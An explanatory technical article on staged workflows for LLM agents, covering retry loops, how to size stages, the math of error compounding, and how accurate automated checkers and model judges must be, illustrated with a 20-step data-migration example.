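# Staged workflows with automated checkers for LLM agents: retrying on error messages and choosing the size of stages

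## What is a staged workflow with a checker at each stage?

A staged workflow splits a long task for a large language model into stages and automatically checks the output of each stage before the next one begins. The checker can be a compiler, a test suite, a program that checks a file's format, or sometimes a second language model. When an output fails, the model tries that stage again, usually with the error message in its prompt. Engineers build systems this way because language models make occasional mistakes, and an early mistake in a long task tends to spoil the later stages. *UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example, a 31-stage workflow that tests computer chip designs, with a separate checker for each stage.

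### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text (the prompt) and produces text. One such exchange is a model call. The model has no memory between calls and can't start a new one itself, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. An ordinary program called the harness therefore builds the prompts, runs tools and checkers, stores results and decides whether to call the model again. A model and a harness together make an agent, a system that can act, look at the result and act again.

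Some people use "harness" only for the code that runs the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while others use "harness" for everything except the model. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader sense, counting context, memory, tools, verification and repeated execution as part of the harness. This is the useful sense for staged workflows.

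A model can answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should give the same text every time.

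In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which researchers sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The researchers traced the variation to traffic on the server. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size varies with traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. When the researchers forced a fixed order, all 1,000 answers matched.

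Much of this variation is harmless, as the example of Queens and New York City suggests. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks that required tools such as a calendar or an email search. The final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a checker that compared each output with a reference text would reject much good work. The search terms and other arguments the models gave the tools also varied a good deal, but that variation did not predict failure. Variation in which tools a model used, and in what order, did predict failure. The more consistent half of the cases were 90.2% correct, and the less consistent half were 61.2% correct. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about business processes, where a difference between two runs matters only if it affects a property that the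 process depends on.

Other variation does decide whether an attempt succeeds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses unit tests to score each repair. An agent using the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% all five times. Simply trying again can help with the roughly 27% of problems that it solved in some attempts but not others. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation either.

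### The retry loop

A step is the smallest unit of work that can be right or wrong on its own. A stage is one or more steps that the model does together, with a check at the end. For each stage, the harness builds a prompt from the stage's instructions and the last accepted state, which is the stored output of the stages that have already passed. The model then generates an output. If the checker accepts it, the harness stores it and moves to the next stage. If the checker rejects it, the harness tries the stage again, up to the retry budget (the maximum number of attempts allowed for one stage). If the budget runs out, the run stops or goes to a person.

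```
state = original input
for each stage:
    feedback = nothing
    accepted = false
    repeat up to retry_budget times:
        prompt = build_prompt(stage, state, feedback)
        output = call_model(prompt)
        accepted, message = check(stage, output)
        if accepted:
            state = store(state, output)
            leave the repeat loop
        feedback = (output, message)   # or nothing, for a fresh attempt
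    if not accepted:
        stop, or pass the stage to a person
return state
```

The line that sets `feedback` after a rejection involves a choice between retrying with feedback and making a fresh attempt, also called resampling. In a retry with feedback, the new prompt contains the checker's error message and usually the failed output too. In a fresh attempt, the harness sends only the original prompt again and relies on chance to produce something better. Feedback gives the model more information but risks anchoring, the tendency of a model to reproduce its failed output when that output is in the prompt. Feedback also requires a checker that returns a message. The verifiers in the formal model of Zhao and colleagues return only a tag such as accept or reject, which is enough for a fresh attempt.

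`build_prompt` also determines the handoff, which is the information one stage passes to the next. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much text the model reads in a chain where each step needs only the previous step's result. The total grows in proportion to the number of steps if each prompt includes only that result, and with the square of the number of steps if each prompt repeats the whole history. For 20 results of equal size, the model reads roughly 20 results' worth of text with the first method and 210 with the second.

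UCAgent's harness follows this loop closely. It advances only when a stage's output passes its checker, returns a concrete error message when the output fails, and saves its progress at every transition so that an interrupted run can resume. Engineers can also insert checkers that pause the run for human review. While writing test cases for one chip module, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 67 times before the workflow completed, so a low limit on retries might have stopped a run that later succeeded.

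### A 20-step example

Suppose a shop is moving its customer and order records from an old system to a new one, and a language model converts them in 20 steps. One step splits full names into first names and surnames. Step 7 converts order totals to whole cents, step 8 rewrites order dates in a standard form, and a later step uses those dates to work out which warranties have expired. Suppose also that, given correct input, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Without checks, it would get all 20 steps right in only about 36% of runs.

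The harness has two kinds of checker. A schema validator compares every record with a written description of the format, which lists the required fields and the type of each (number, date or text). Tests check the content, for example that the number of orders is the same before and after conversion, and that the converted totals add up to the figure in the old system's accounts.

Order 1047 has a total of 1.250,00 euros, in the continental European style with a comma before the cents. At step 7 the model copies the figure instead of converting it:

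```
old record         order 1047, total "1.250,00"
output 1           {"order_id": 1047, "total_cents": "1.250,00"}
schema validator   REJECT: order 1047, field total_cents:
                   expected integer, found text "1.250,00"
output 2           {"order_id": 1047, "total_cents": 125000}
schema validator   ACCEPT
tests              ACCEPT
```

The message gives the record, the field, the rule and the offending value. UCAgent's checkers produce similar messages. Each function in the chip's specification has a label, and the checker flags any label that appears in the specification or the test code but not in both.

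Both kinds of checker are needed here. If 1.250 had been read as one and a quarter, the second output would have been 125. The schema validator would have accepted that because 125 is an integer, but the test on the sum would have caught the error.

Neither catches everything. Suppose that at step 8 the model takes 03/04/2025 for 4 March when the shop meant 3 April. The date is well formed, no order is missing and the totals still add up, so the output passes, and the warranty step will use the wrong date. This is a false acceptance, a wrong output that the checker accepts. A false rejection is the opposite, a correct output that the checker rejects. For example, a schema that requires a surname will reject a correct record for any customer who has only one name, and a retry can pass only if the model invents a surname. The accepted-error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

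The flat 95% is a simplification that probably overstates how much retrying helps. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues give an idea of how much. Over five attempts, Devstral-2 solved 76.2% of the problems at least once and 49.1% every time. If it had had the same 63.5% chance on every problem, five independent attempts would have solved over 99% at least once and about 10% every time. The model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails on others, where a sixth attempt would help little.

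### Four things that people call granularity

"Granularity" sounds like a single dial, but people use the word for at least four quantities.

| Quantity | What could vary in the 20-step conversion |
|---|---|
| Steps per model call | One call does all 20 steps, or each step has its own call |
| Steps between checks | The checkers run after every step, after every fifth step, or only at the end |
| Subtasks per worker | One agent does the whole conversion, or separate agents take customers, orders and warranties |
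| Work redone after a failure | A rejection after step 10 sends the harness back to step 10, to step 6 or to step 1 |

Stage granularity is the number of steps per stage, or equivalently, between checks. It can vary independently of how many steps each model call covers, how much work is redone after a failure, and how many agents share the work. For example, the harness could make 20 separate calls, one per step, and run the checkers after every fifth, making each stage five steps long. If the check after step 10 failed, the harness could roll back, which means discarding the work since the last accepted stage and redoing steps 6 to 10. If the error message clearly pointed to step 9, it could instead keep steps 6 to 8. Zhao and colleagues also treat the number of model calls separately from the interval between checks, and derive the cost of rolling back as a function of that interval.

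In real systems the four often change together, because the simplest design gives each stage one call, one check, one worker and one stored result. This makes comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose a team goes from 4 stages to 20 and more of its conversions succeed. The model now has less to do in each call, the checkers run five times as often, each worker may start with a shorter context, and a failure loses less work. Any of these could explain the gain. To find out which one does, an experiment has to change one and keep the other three constant.

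### Free-running agents and checks at the end

*Building effective agents* (Anthropic, 2024) distinguishes workflows from agents in the narrow sense. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the path, whereas an agent directs its own process and chooses its own tools. The simplest workflow in the post is prompt chaining, which feeds the output of one model call into the next and can include a programmatic check, or "gate", between calls. A staged workflow is prompt chaining with a gate after every stage and a rule for what happens when an output fails the check.

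A freely planning agent given the shop's records would choose the order of work, which tests to run and when to stop. That flexibility is useful when nobody can list the steps beforehand, but the agent may skip a required action or do it wrongly. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of work at the company Imprint, describes a model that was meant to mark pull requests (proposed code changes) in a chat channel once they had been merged. It worked well, except that it sometimes marked requests that were still open, and then nobody reviewed them. The team responded by letting a script control the sequence and call a model only for the steps that require one. They still start every workflow with the model controlling the sequence and rewrite the ones that prove too slow or unreliable.

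The two designs combine easily. Within each stage of UCAgent, the model plans freely, calls tools and reacts to their results. It can also request the next stage, but the harness advances only if the current stage's output passes the checker.

In another design, the harness lets the model run through all 20 steps and then applies the schema validator and the tests once. SWE-bench Verified scores agents this way. A check at the end can catch inconsistencies between stages, such as an order that refers to a customer dropped in another step, so it is often worth having even when each stage has its own checker. If it is the only check, though, a rejection may not show which step went wrong, and a harness that has saved no intermediate results has to restart from step 1.

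### What cloud providers recommend

Cloud providers' guidance already covers staged workflows. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends dividing agent workflows into stages, storing each stage's output durably, checking it against a schema and quality thresholds before advancing, and restarting from the last completed stage after a failure. Google Cloud recommends a fixed sequence for repeatable processes, such as a data pipeline in which one agent extracts the data, another cleans it and another loads it into a database. It also warns that a loop with a badly defined exit condition can run indefinitely, and suggests setting a maximum number of iterations. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* also recommends sequential stages for data transformation, but advises against them where early stages may produce poor output and nothing can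 stop later stages from building on it. A checker between stages is meant to stop poor output from being passed on.

Some of this advice comes from older practice with distributed systems, where "retry" has a narrower meaning. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* reserves retries for transient errors, such as a brief service outage, and prescribes fallbacks for persistent ones. That makes sense for a conventional program, which gives the same bad result each time it runs on the same bad input. But a language model can give a different result from the same input, so a retry may also fix an error in the content.

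Microsoft suggests using a single agent wherever one can do the job reliably, because the overhead of coordinating several often exceeds the benefit. Google Cloud notes that a rigid pipeline adapts badly and cannot easily skip unnecessary steps. AWS lists "too coarse a granularity" as a common mistake, because a failure inside a large stage loses a lot of work, but it doesn't specify how many steps make a stage too coarse. AWS doesn't list stages that are too fine as a mistake, though it does say in the same guidance that a boundary is in the wrong place if it leaves a useless, half-built product.

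## Why can checking each stage make a long task more reliable?

Cloud providers recommend a check after every stage. A staged workflow can improve on one long run partly because its prompts are shorter, which can help even without a checker. With a checker, the workflow can also stop an error before later steps use it, and retry one stage instead of the whole task.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and nothing corrects its mistakes. It then gets all n steps right with probability p^n. With p = 0.95, that gives the 36% for the shop's 20-step conversion.

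| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to some level s. This is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step. For a success rate of one half, that gives 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though it looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps.

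### Retrying one step or restarting the task

Now add a perfect checker, which accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. Suppose also that each new attempt at a step has the same 95% chance as the first. If the harness checks every step and allows three attempts at each, the calculation is:

```
all three attempts at a step fail    0.05^3 = 0.000125
all 20 steps pass                    (1 - 0.000125)^20 = 0.9975
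average attempts per step            1 + 0.05 + 0.05^2 = 1.0525
average attempts for 20 steps        20 x 1.0525 = 21.05
```

The conversion now succeeds 99.75% of the time, and on average it needs only about one extra step attempt. Compare a harness that checks only at the end and restarts from step 1 until a run passes:

```
one run of 20 steps passes           0.95^20 = 0.3585
average number of runs               1 / 0.3585 = 2.79
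average step attempts                20 x 2.79 = 55.8
```

Restarting takes about 56 step attempts instead of 21. If the harness allowed only three runs, the task would also fail about a quarter of the time.

If the harness checks every step but goes back to step 1 after any rejection, it needs about 36 step attempts on average. So about 20 of the saved attempts come from stopping at the first error, and another 15 come from keeping the finished steps.

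For a task of 100 steps, retrying each step takes about 105 attempts, while restarting the whole task takes about 17,000. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that under these assumptions, the number of attempts needed when restarting grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Zhao and colleagues tested this arithmetic on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 steps. In each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. It got about 4.9% of steps wrong, so the formula predicted that 45% of unchecked chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 succeeded. The researchers then added a program that checked results without error. With a check after every step, the model needed an average of 1.049 attempts per step, or about 17 per chain. With one check at the end, it needed an average of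 2.083 runs of the whole chain, or about 33 step attempts.

### Keeping the parts that are right

One run may get the first half of a task right and another run the second half. A harness that accepts only complete runs throws both away. Liu and colleagues express the loss as an inequality. Let a1 and a2 be the chances of solving two independent subproblems in one attempt, and let K be the number of attempts, with K at least 2:

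```
1 - (1 - a1*a2)^K  <  [1 - (1 - a1)^K] x [1 - (1 - a2)^K]
```

The left side is the chance that at least one of K complete runs solves both subproblems. The right side is the chance of solving each at least once when each gets its own K attempts.

Suppose a model solves each of two subproblems half the time and is allowed two attempts. A complete run solves both with probability 1/4, so at least one of two complete runs does so with probability 1 − (3/4)^2, or 43.75%. If each subproblem gets its own two attempts, the model solves each at least once with probability 3/4, and both with probability 9/16, or 56.25%. The difference of 12.5 percentage points is the chance that one complete run solves only the first subproblem and the other solves only the second.

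The same thing happens in the shop's conversion. The success rate is 74% with three attempts at the whole task, 87% with three attempts at each half, and 99.75% with three attempts at each step. Each design uses at most 60 step attempts.

But the shop can't just join the first half of one run to the second half of another, because the later steps use the earlier results. The harness has to get the first half accepted before starting the second half from it. The accepted output must also contain everything the second half needs. Liu and colleagues point out that even a correct intermediate answer may leave out an assumption that later work depends on.

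Their experiments don't measure how much a staged workflow would help. The researchers gave eight models 250 pairs of unrelated maths problems. On average, the models solved both problems in a single run 8.2% of the time. Given 32 or 128 runs, depending on the model, they solved both in the same run at least once for 33.3% of pairs. But for the staged method, the researchers recorded only whether the model solved the second problem, so the scores aren't comparable.

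### What shorter prompts contribute

A stage's prompt can leave out most of what happened earlier in the task, and Sinha and colleagues provide good evidence that this can help. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

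To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the prompt with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so a longer prompt lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Using larger models reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse as the share of mistakes rose. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the way that best fits what came before, and another mistake fits well after many mistakes.

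When the Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before answering, however, they were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. For models without thinking, removing the earlier history from the prompt reduced self-conditioning, and a staged harness can also remove that history. Asking the models to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

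Errors in the prompt can still affect newer reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 of these models on eight tasks in maths, science, code and puzzles, and found that failed attempts in the prompt made new attempts worse. The effect was largest in small open models, but frontier models showed it too. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an old running total gives a model little to copy when its next job is to look up a different word, whereas a failed solution to the same problem gives it a whole line of reasoning. The models' new solutions did stay close to the failed ones. In a staged workflow with a recent model, failed attempts at the current stage may therefore be a bigger danger than old mistakes in finished stages.

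Length can reduce accuracy even when the prompt contains no mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments in which adding only whitespace reduced accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as a starting value plus an amount proportional to the number of steps so far. Under that model, the total error from the growing part is roughly proportional to the square of the run's length, so splitting a run into shorter ones reduces that total.

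Suppose a model's error rate is 1.1% on the first step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. It completes 20 steps without an error 66% of the time. If the harness splits the work into four stages of five steps, and each stage starts with a short prompt that resets the error rate to 1.1%, the figure rises to 77% even without a checker.

A single long call has to get all 20 steps of a task right, just as 20 separate calls do. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in reply to the objection that splitting a task creates more places where it can fail. With separate calls, the harness can catch failures one at a time.

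### Catching errors before later steps use them

In the shop's conversion, a wrong date at step 8 leads to a wrong warranty later, even if the model calculates the warranty correctly from that date. This is common in long tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, separates ordinary mistakes in coding or statistics from those that arise because a session is long. Mistakes due to session length made up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest category of these was cascade errors, where the model did the current turn correctly but started from a wrong earlier result.

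Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a 20-step task, an error would enter at about step 4 and surface about 13 steps later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty material.

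These results suggest that a checker needs to be able to stop the run, since the agents mostly carried on despite the evidence. Rollback, which restores the agent's earlier state, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Claude, a language model, made these judgements. The sample contains only failed runs, so the figures don't show how often errors occur or how often agents recover from them.

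### When errors cluster

The formula p^n assumes that every step is equally hard and that one mistake has no effect on the next, but neither is true in general. In each row of this table, the average error rate is 5% per step, and the last column assumes a perfect checker and independent attempts.

| Where the errors fall | 20 steps right without checks | With up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
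| 5% at every step | 36% | 99.75% |
| 50% at two steps, none at the other 18 | 25% | 77% |
| 10% at every step in half of the jobs, none in the other half | 56% | 99% |

The formula p^n overestimates the chance of success when a few steps are much harder than the rest, but underestimates it when a few jobs are much harder than the others, because many of the errors then occur in jobs that would have failed anyway.

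Agents are also more likely to make an error right after another error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% wrong after an incorrect one. If those rates held throughout a run, the chance of getting 20 steps right would be 0.97^20, or 54%, because each step in an error-free run follows a correct one. Using the average error rate over a long run, about 4.8%, to calculate p^n would underestimate that chance at 37%. To predict success, a team therefore needs the error rate after correct steps only.

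These rates come from observation, so they don't prove that one mistake causes the next. A hard task could cause both. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence of a causal effect because they controlled the errors in the history. The formula p^n also treats every mistake as fatal, but in *Locating Hidden Failures*, about 30% of the runs with a mistake still solved the task, while 69.5% never recovered.

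The case for retrying each stage mostly holds even if failures cluster between steps. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of success that allows steps to depend on each other. With a perfect checker, the bound is (1 − r^R)^n, where R is the number of attempts allowed and r is the highest failure rate of any step that starts from correct work. The 99.75% in the example therefore holds as long as no step fails more than 5% of the time, however the steps are related. An average failure rate of 5% isn't enough, as the second row of the table shows.

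The bound requires repeated attempts at the same step to be independent and equally likely to succeed. Devstral-2's uneven results on SWE-bench Verified have already shown that this can be unrealistic. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, p^n predicted the success of whole chains fairly well, but GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply depending on which number it had to transform. Liu and colleagues found similar variation when a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiplied six-digit numbers in base 7. The model solved 14% of the problems on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, it would have solved 99% within 32.

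### How reliability falls with task length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how task length affects success across 23,392 runs of ten open models on 396 tasks. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With a standard agent loop, the models succeeded in 76.3% of attempts at tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% at tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% at tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% at longer tasks.

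The decline depended heavily on the type of work. Software engineering scores, which included credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups of tasks, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it involves. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

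Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than p^n predicts. They treat a task in the 30-minute to two-hour group as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, for the longer ones, and the model succeeded on 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted, though some by less than the margin of error. DeepSeek V3 reached 84.8% against a prediction of 74%, and Mistral Small 3.2 reached 62.6% against 30%. The groups also contain different tasks, not longer versions of the same ones, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the formula.

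Khanal and colleagues also suggest splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. They estimate that this could raise Qwen3 30B's success on the longest tasks from 34.3% towards the 75.8% it achieves on short ones, but they don't account for the need for every part to succeed. If a task has four parts and each succeeds 75.8% of the time, all four succeed only 33% of the time, which is about what the model already achieves without splitting. With a perfect checker and up to three independent attempts at each part, all four would succeed about 94% of the time.

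## How good does a checker have to be, and can the model check itself?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed a perfect checker. With a real one, false acceptances limit how reliable the whole task can be, and a larger retry budget doesn't raise that limit.

### The accepted-error rate

The accepted-error rate depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the checker makes each kind of mistake:

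```
e = chance that the model gets the step wrong
m = chance that the checker accepts a wrong output
f = chance that the checker rejects a correct output

correct and accepted     (1 - e) x (1 - f)
wrong and accepted       e x m
accepted-error rate      e*m / [(1 - e)(1 - f) + e*m]
average attempts         1 / [(1 - e)(1 - f) + e*m]
```

Zhao and colleagues prove this for independent attempts and a checker whose error rates don't depend on the content of the output. In the shop's conversion, the model gets 5% of steps wrong. Suppose the checker misses one error in five and never rejects a correct output:

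```
correct and accepted     0.95
wrong and accepted       0.05 x 0.2 = 0.01
accepted-error rate      0.01 / 0.96 = 1.04%
all 20 steps right       (1 - 0.0104)^20 = 81%
```

This is much better than the 36% without a checker but well below the 99.75% with a perfect checker and three attempts per step.

False rejections add attempts and make the result less accurate, because each one throws away a correct output and gives the model another chance to produce a wrong one that passes. If the same checker rejects 10% of correct outputs, the model needs 1.16 attempts per step instead of 1.04, and the success rate falls from 81% to 79%. If it rejects half of them, the model needs 2.06 attempts per step and the success rate falls to 66%.

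### Why a larger retry budget doesn't help

This table uses the checker that misses one error in five and never rejects a correct output. A run stops if any step uses up its retry budget.

| Attempts allowed per step | Finished, all 20 steps right | Finished with an error | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 2 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 19% | almost 0% |

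Retrying turns stopped runs into finished ones, but in every row about 19% of the finished runs contain an error. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if the model's way of generating outputs and the checker's way of testing them stay fixed for a given step, more attempts make the budget less likely to run out but don't change the accepted-error rate. The chance that an attempt produces a correct output that passes is the same every time, and so is the chance that it produces a wrong one that passes. An output that passes on the tenth attempt is therefore no more trustworthy than one that passes on the first. A retry with feedback changes the prompt, so it could raise or lower accuracy.

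Zhao and colleagues also analyse a harness that keeps its last attempt when the budget runs out, instead of stopping. This harness always finishes, but with the checker in the table, every output it keeps this way is wrong, because that checker rejects only wrong outputs.

### The threshold for a whole task

Suppose a team can tolerate a failure rate of δ for a task with N steps, each checked separately. Liu and colleagues show that some finite retry budget can guarantee this only if the accepted-error rate at each step is below

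```
1 - (1 - δ)^(1/N)
```

For 20 steps, this gives the limits below. The last column shows what each limit requires of the checker, assuming that the model gets 5% of steps wrong and the checker never rejects a correct output.

| Tolerable failure rate for the task | Accepted-error rate must be below | Share of errors missed must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.26% | 4.9% |
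| 1% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

The first and last columns nearly match because the model averages one error per 20 steps. More generally, the share of errors the checker can miss is roughly δ divided by the average number of errors per run. For a 100-step task with the same model and a tolerable failure rate of 10%, the checker can miss only 2% of errors. For a 20-step task with the same tolerable failure rate and a model that gets 1% of steps wrong, it can miss about half. A better model can therefore work with a weaker checker, but the errors that remain may also be harder to catch.

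A checker can reject many attempts and still be good enough. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 100-step task in which half of all attempts fail the check, but only 0.02% of accepted outputs are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

The threshold rests on the same assumptions about attempts and steps as the earlier bound for a perfect checker, and those assumptions rule out most retries with feedback. The accepted-error rate must be below the limit at every step that starts from correct work, and the run must stop when a budget runs out. The threshold is for a guarantee that covers the worst case, where an accepted error always ruins the result, so a workflow that can repair errors later may succeed with a worse checker.

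Confirming that a checker meets such a low limit is also hard. To be 95% confident that the accepted-error rate is below 0.26%, a team would have to inspect about 1,170 accepted outputs and find no errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* addresses a similar problem for models' own error rates. On variations of school maths problems, a small subset of inputs caused most of the failures. Sampling those inputs more often required up to 156 times fewer model calls than uniform sampling. A team could use the same approach to look for inputs that its checker gets wrong.

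### What different checkers miss

| Checker | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validator | The required fields are there and have the right types | A wrong value of the right type, such as 125 cents instead of 125000 |
| Compiler or type checker | The code follows the rules of the language | Code that runs but computes the wrong thing |
| Tests | The output is right in the cases tried | Cases that nobody thought of, such as a day and month in the wrong order |
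| Simulator | The design works under simulated conditions | Conditions that the simulation leaves out or gets wrong |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A formal statement that differs from what its author meant |
| Second model | Another model found no fault | Whatever that model misunderstands, including mistakes that both models make |

A check of form can be almost useless for catching errors in content. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype whose outputs were all valid JSON (a standard text format for data), but none of them met the data contract, the agreed description of what each record should contain. A checker that tested only for valid JSON would have accepted every one.

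The engineers raised compliance from 0% to 100% by giving the model less to do. In the new pipeline that Microsoft describes, the model only decides which section of the summary each record belongs in and fills in a few fields that require judgement. Ordinary code then builds each output record from the original and adds the model's answers, matching them by record identifier. The model can no longer damage the fields that the code copies, but it can still put a record in the wrong section, and that record may comply with the schema.

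The shop could do the same. Converting a total to cents doesn't need a language model if the old system's number format is known. If ordinary code did 10 of the 20 steps without error and the imperfect checker tested the other 10, the success rate would rise from 81% to 90%.

Tests check content, but someone has to decide how close a result must be to pass. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write kernels, which are small, fast programs for specialised chips. The tests compare each kernel's results with those of a slower reference program. Because the chip's number format is imprecise, they allow a tolerance of 0.01 for most tasks and up to 0.1 for some, so a kernel with a small systematic error could pass.

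A proof checker such as Lean misses far fewer errors, but many tasks have no formal statement to prove. Models can check almost anything, but much less reliably. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that reward models, which are trained to score outputs, and language models acting as judges often accept wrong answers. Judges also tend to favour their own outputs, and reward models can favour longer answers, which can help wrong answers pass.

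The checker must also cover everything the harness passes to the next stage. Liu and colleagues point out that checking a final answer doesn't verify the reasoning behind it. If the harness checks only the answer but passes on both, the next stage receives unchecked reasoning.

### Checking the same output more than once

Unlike a schema validator, a model acting as a judge can give different results on the same output, so a second check may catch an error that the first one missed. In this table, each check independently misses 20% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs. The model still gets 5% of steps wrong, and retries are unlimited.

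| Rule for accepting an output | 20 steps right | Model attempts | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check passes | 79% | 23 | 23 |
| Two out of two pass | 95% | 26 | 52 |
| Three out of three pass | 99% | 29 | 87 |
| At least two out of three pass | 89% | 22 | 65 |

Requiring every check to pass improves accuracy as long as wrong outputs are less likely to pass than correct ones, but each added check also rejects more correct outputs. Liu and colleagues show that this becomes impractical in very long tasks, which need more checks per output to meet a stricter accuracy threshold. Majority voting avoids the problem if correct outputs pass more than half the time and wrong ones pass less than half the time. On a 20-step task, requiring three out of three checks to pass is still practical and much more accurate than requiring a majority.

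Checking can easily use more tokens than the work itself. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to check its own steps, one check used 87% as many tokens as one attempt. At that rate, 20 steps with one check per output use as many tokens as about 43 attempts, and with three checks per output, as many as about 105. Stopping at the first rejection reduces the 105 to about 95.

These results assume that the checks make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the checker misses the same 20% of errors every time, perhaps because it reads dates the way the model does, and always catches the rest. Three checks then let through the same errors as one but reject more correct outputs, so the success rate falls from 79% to 75%.

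Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the particular output. The model also treated its natural mistakes differently from errors the researchers had planted. So a team that tests a checker only on planted errors may misjudge how many errors it misses.

Using different checkers is one way to avoid shared blind spots. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day*, which is about evaluating language models, recommends trusting a conclusion only if it still holds with a different judge. It separates noise caused by the judge's limits from noise caused by an ambiguous task, because the two need different fixes. For example, if nothing in a record shows whether 03/04/2025 is in March or April, changing the judge won't resolve the ambiguity.

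Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 checkers, a mix of judges and reward models, to choose the best of many answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The checkers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gave bad checkers too much influence. Weighting the checkers by accuracy improved results by up to 11.2 points, but the researchers used the correct answers to set those weights.

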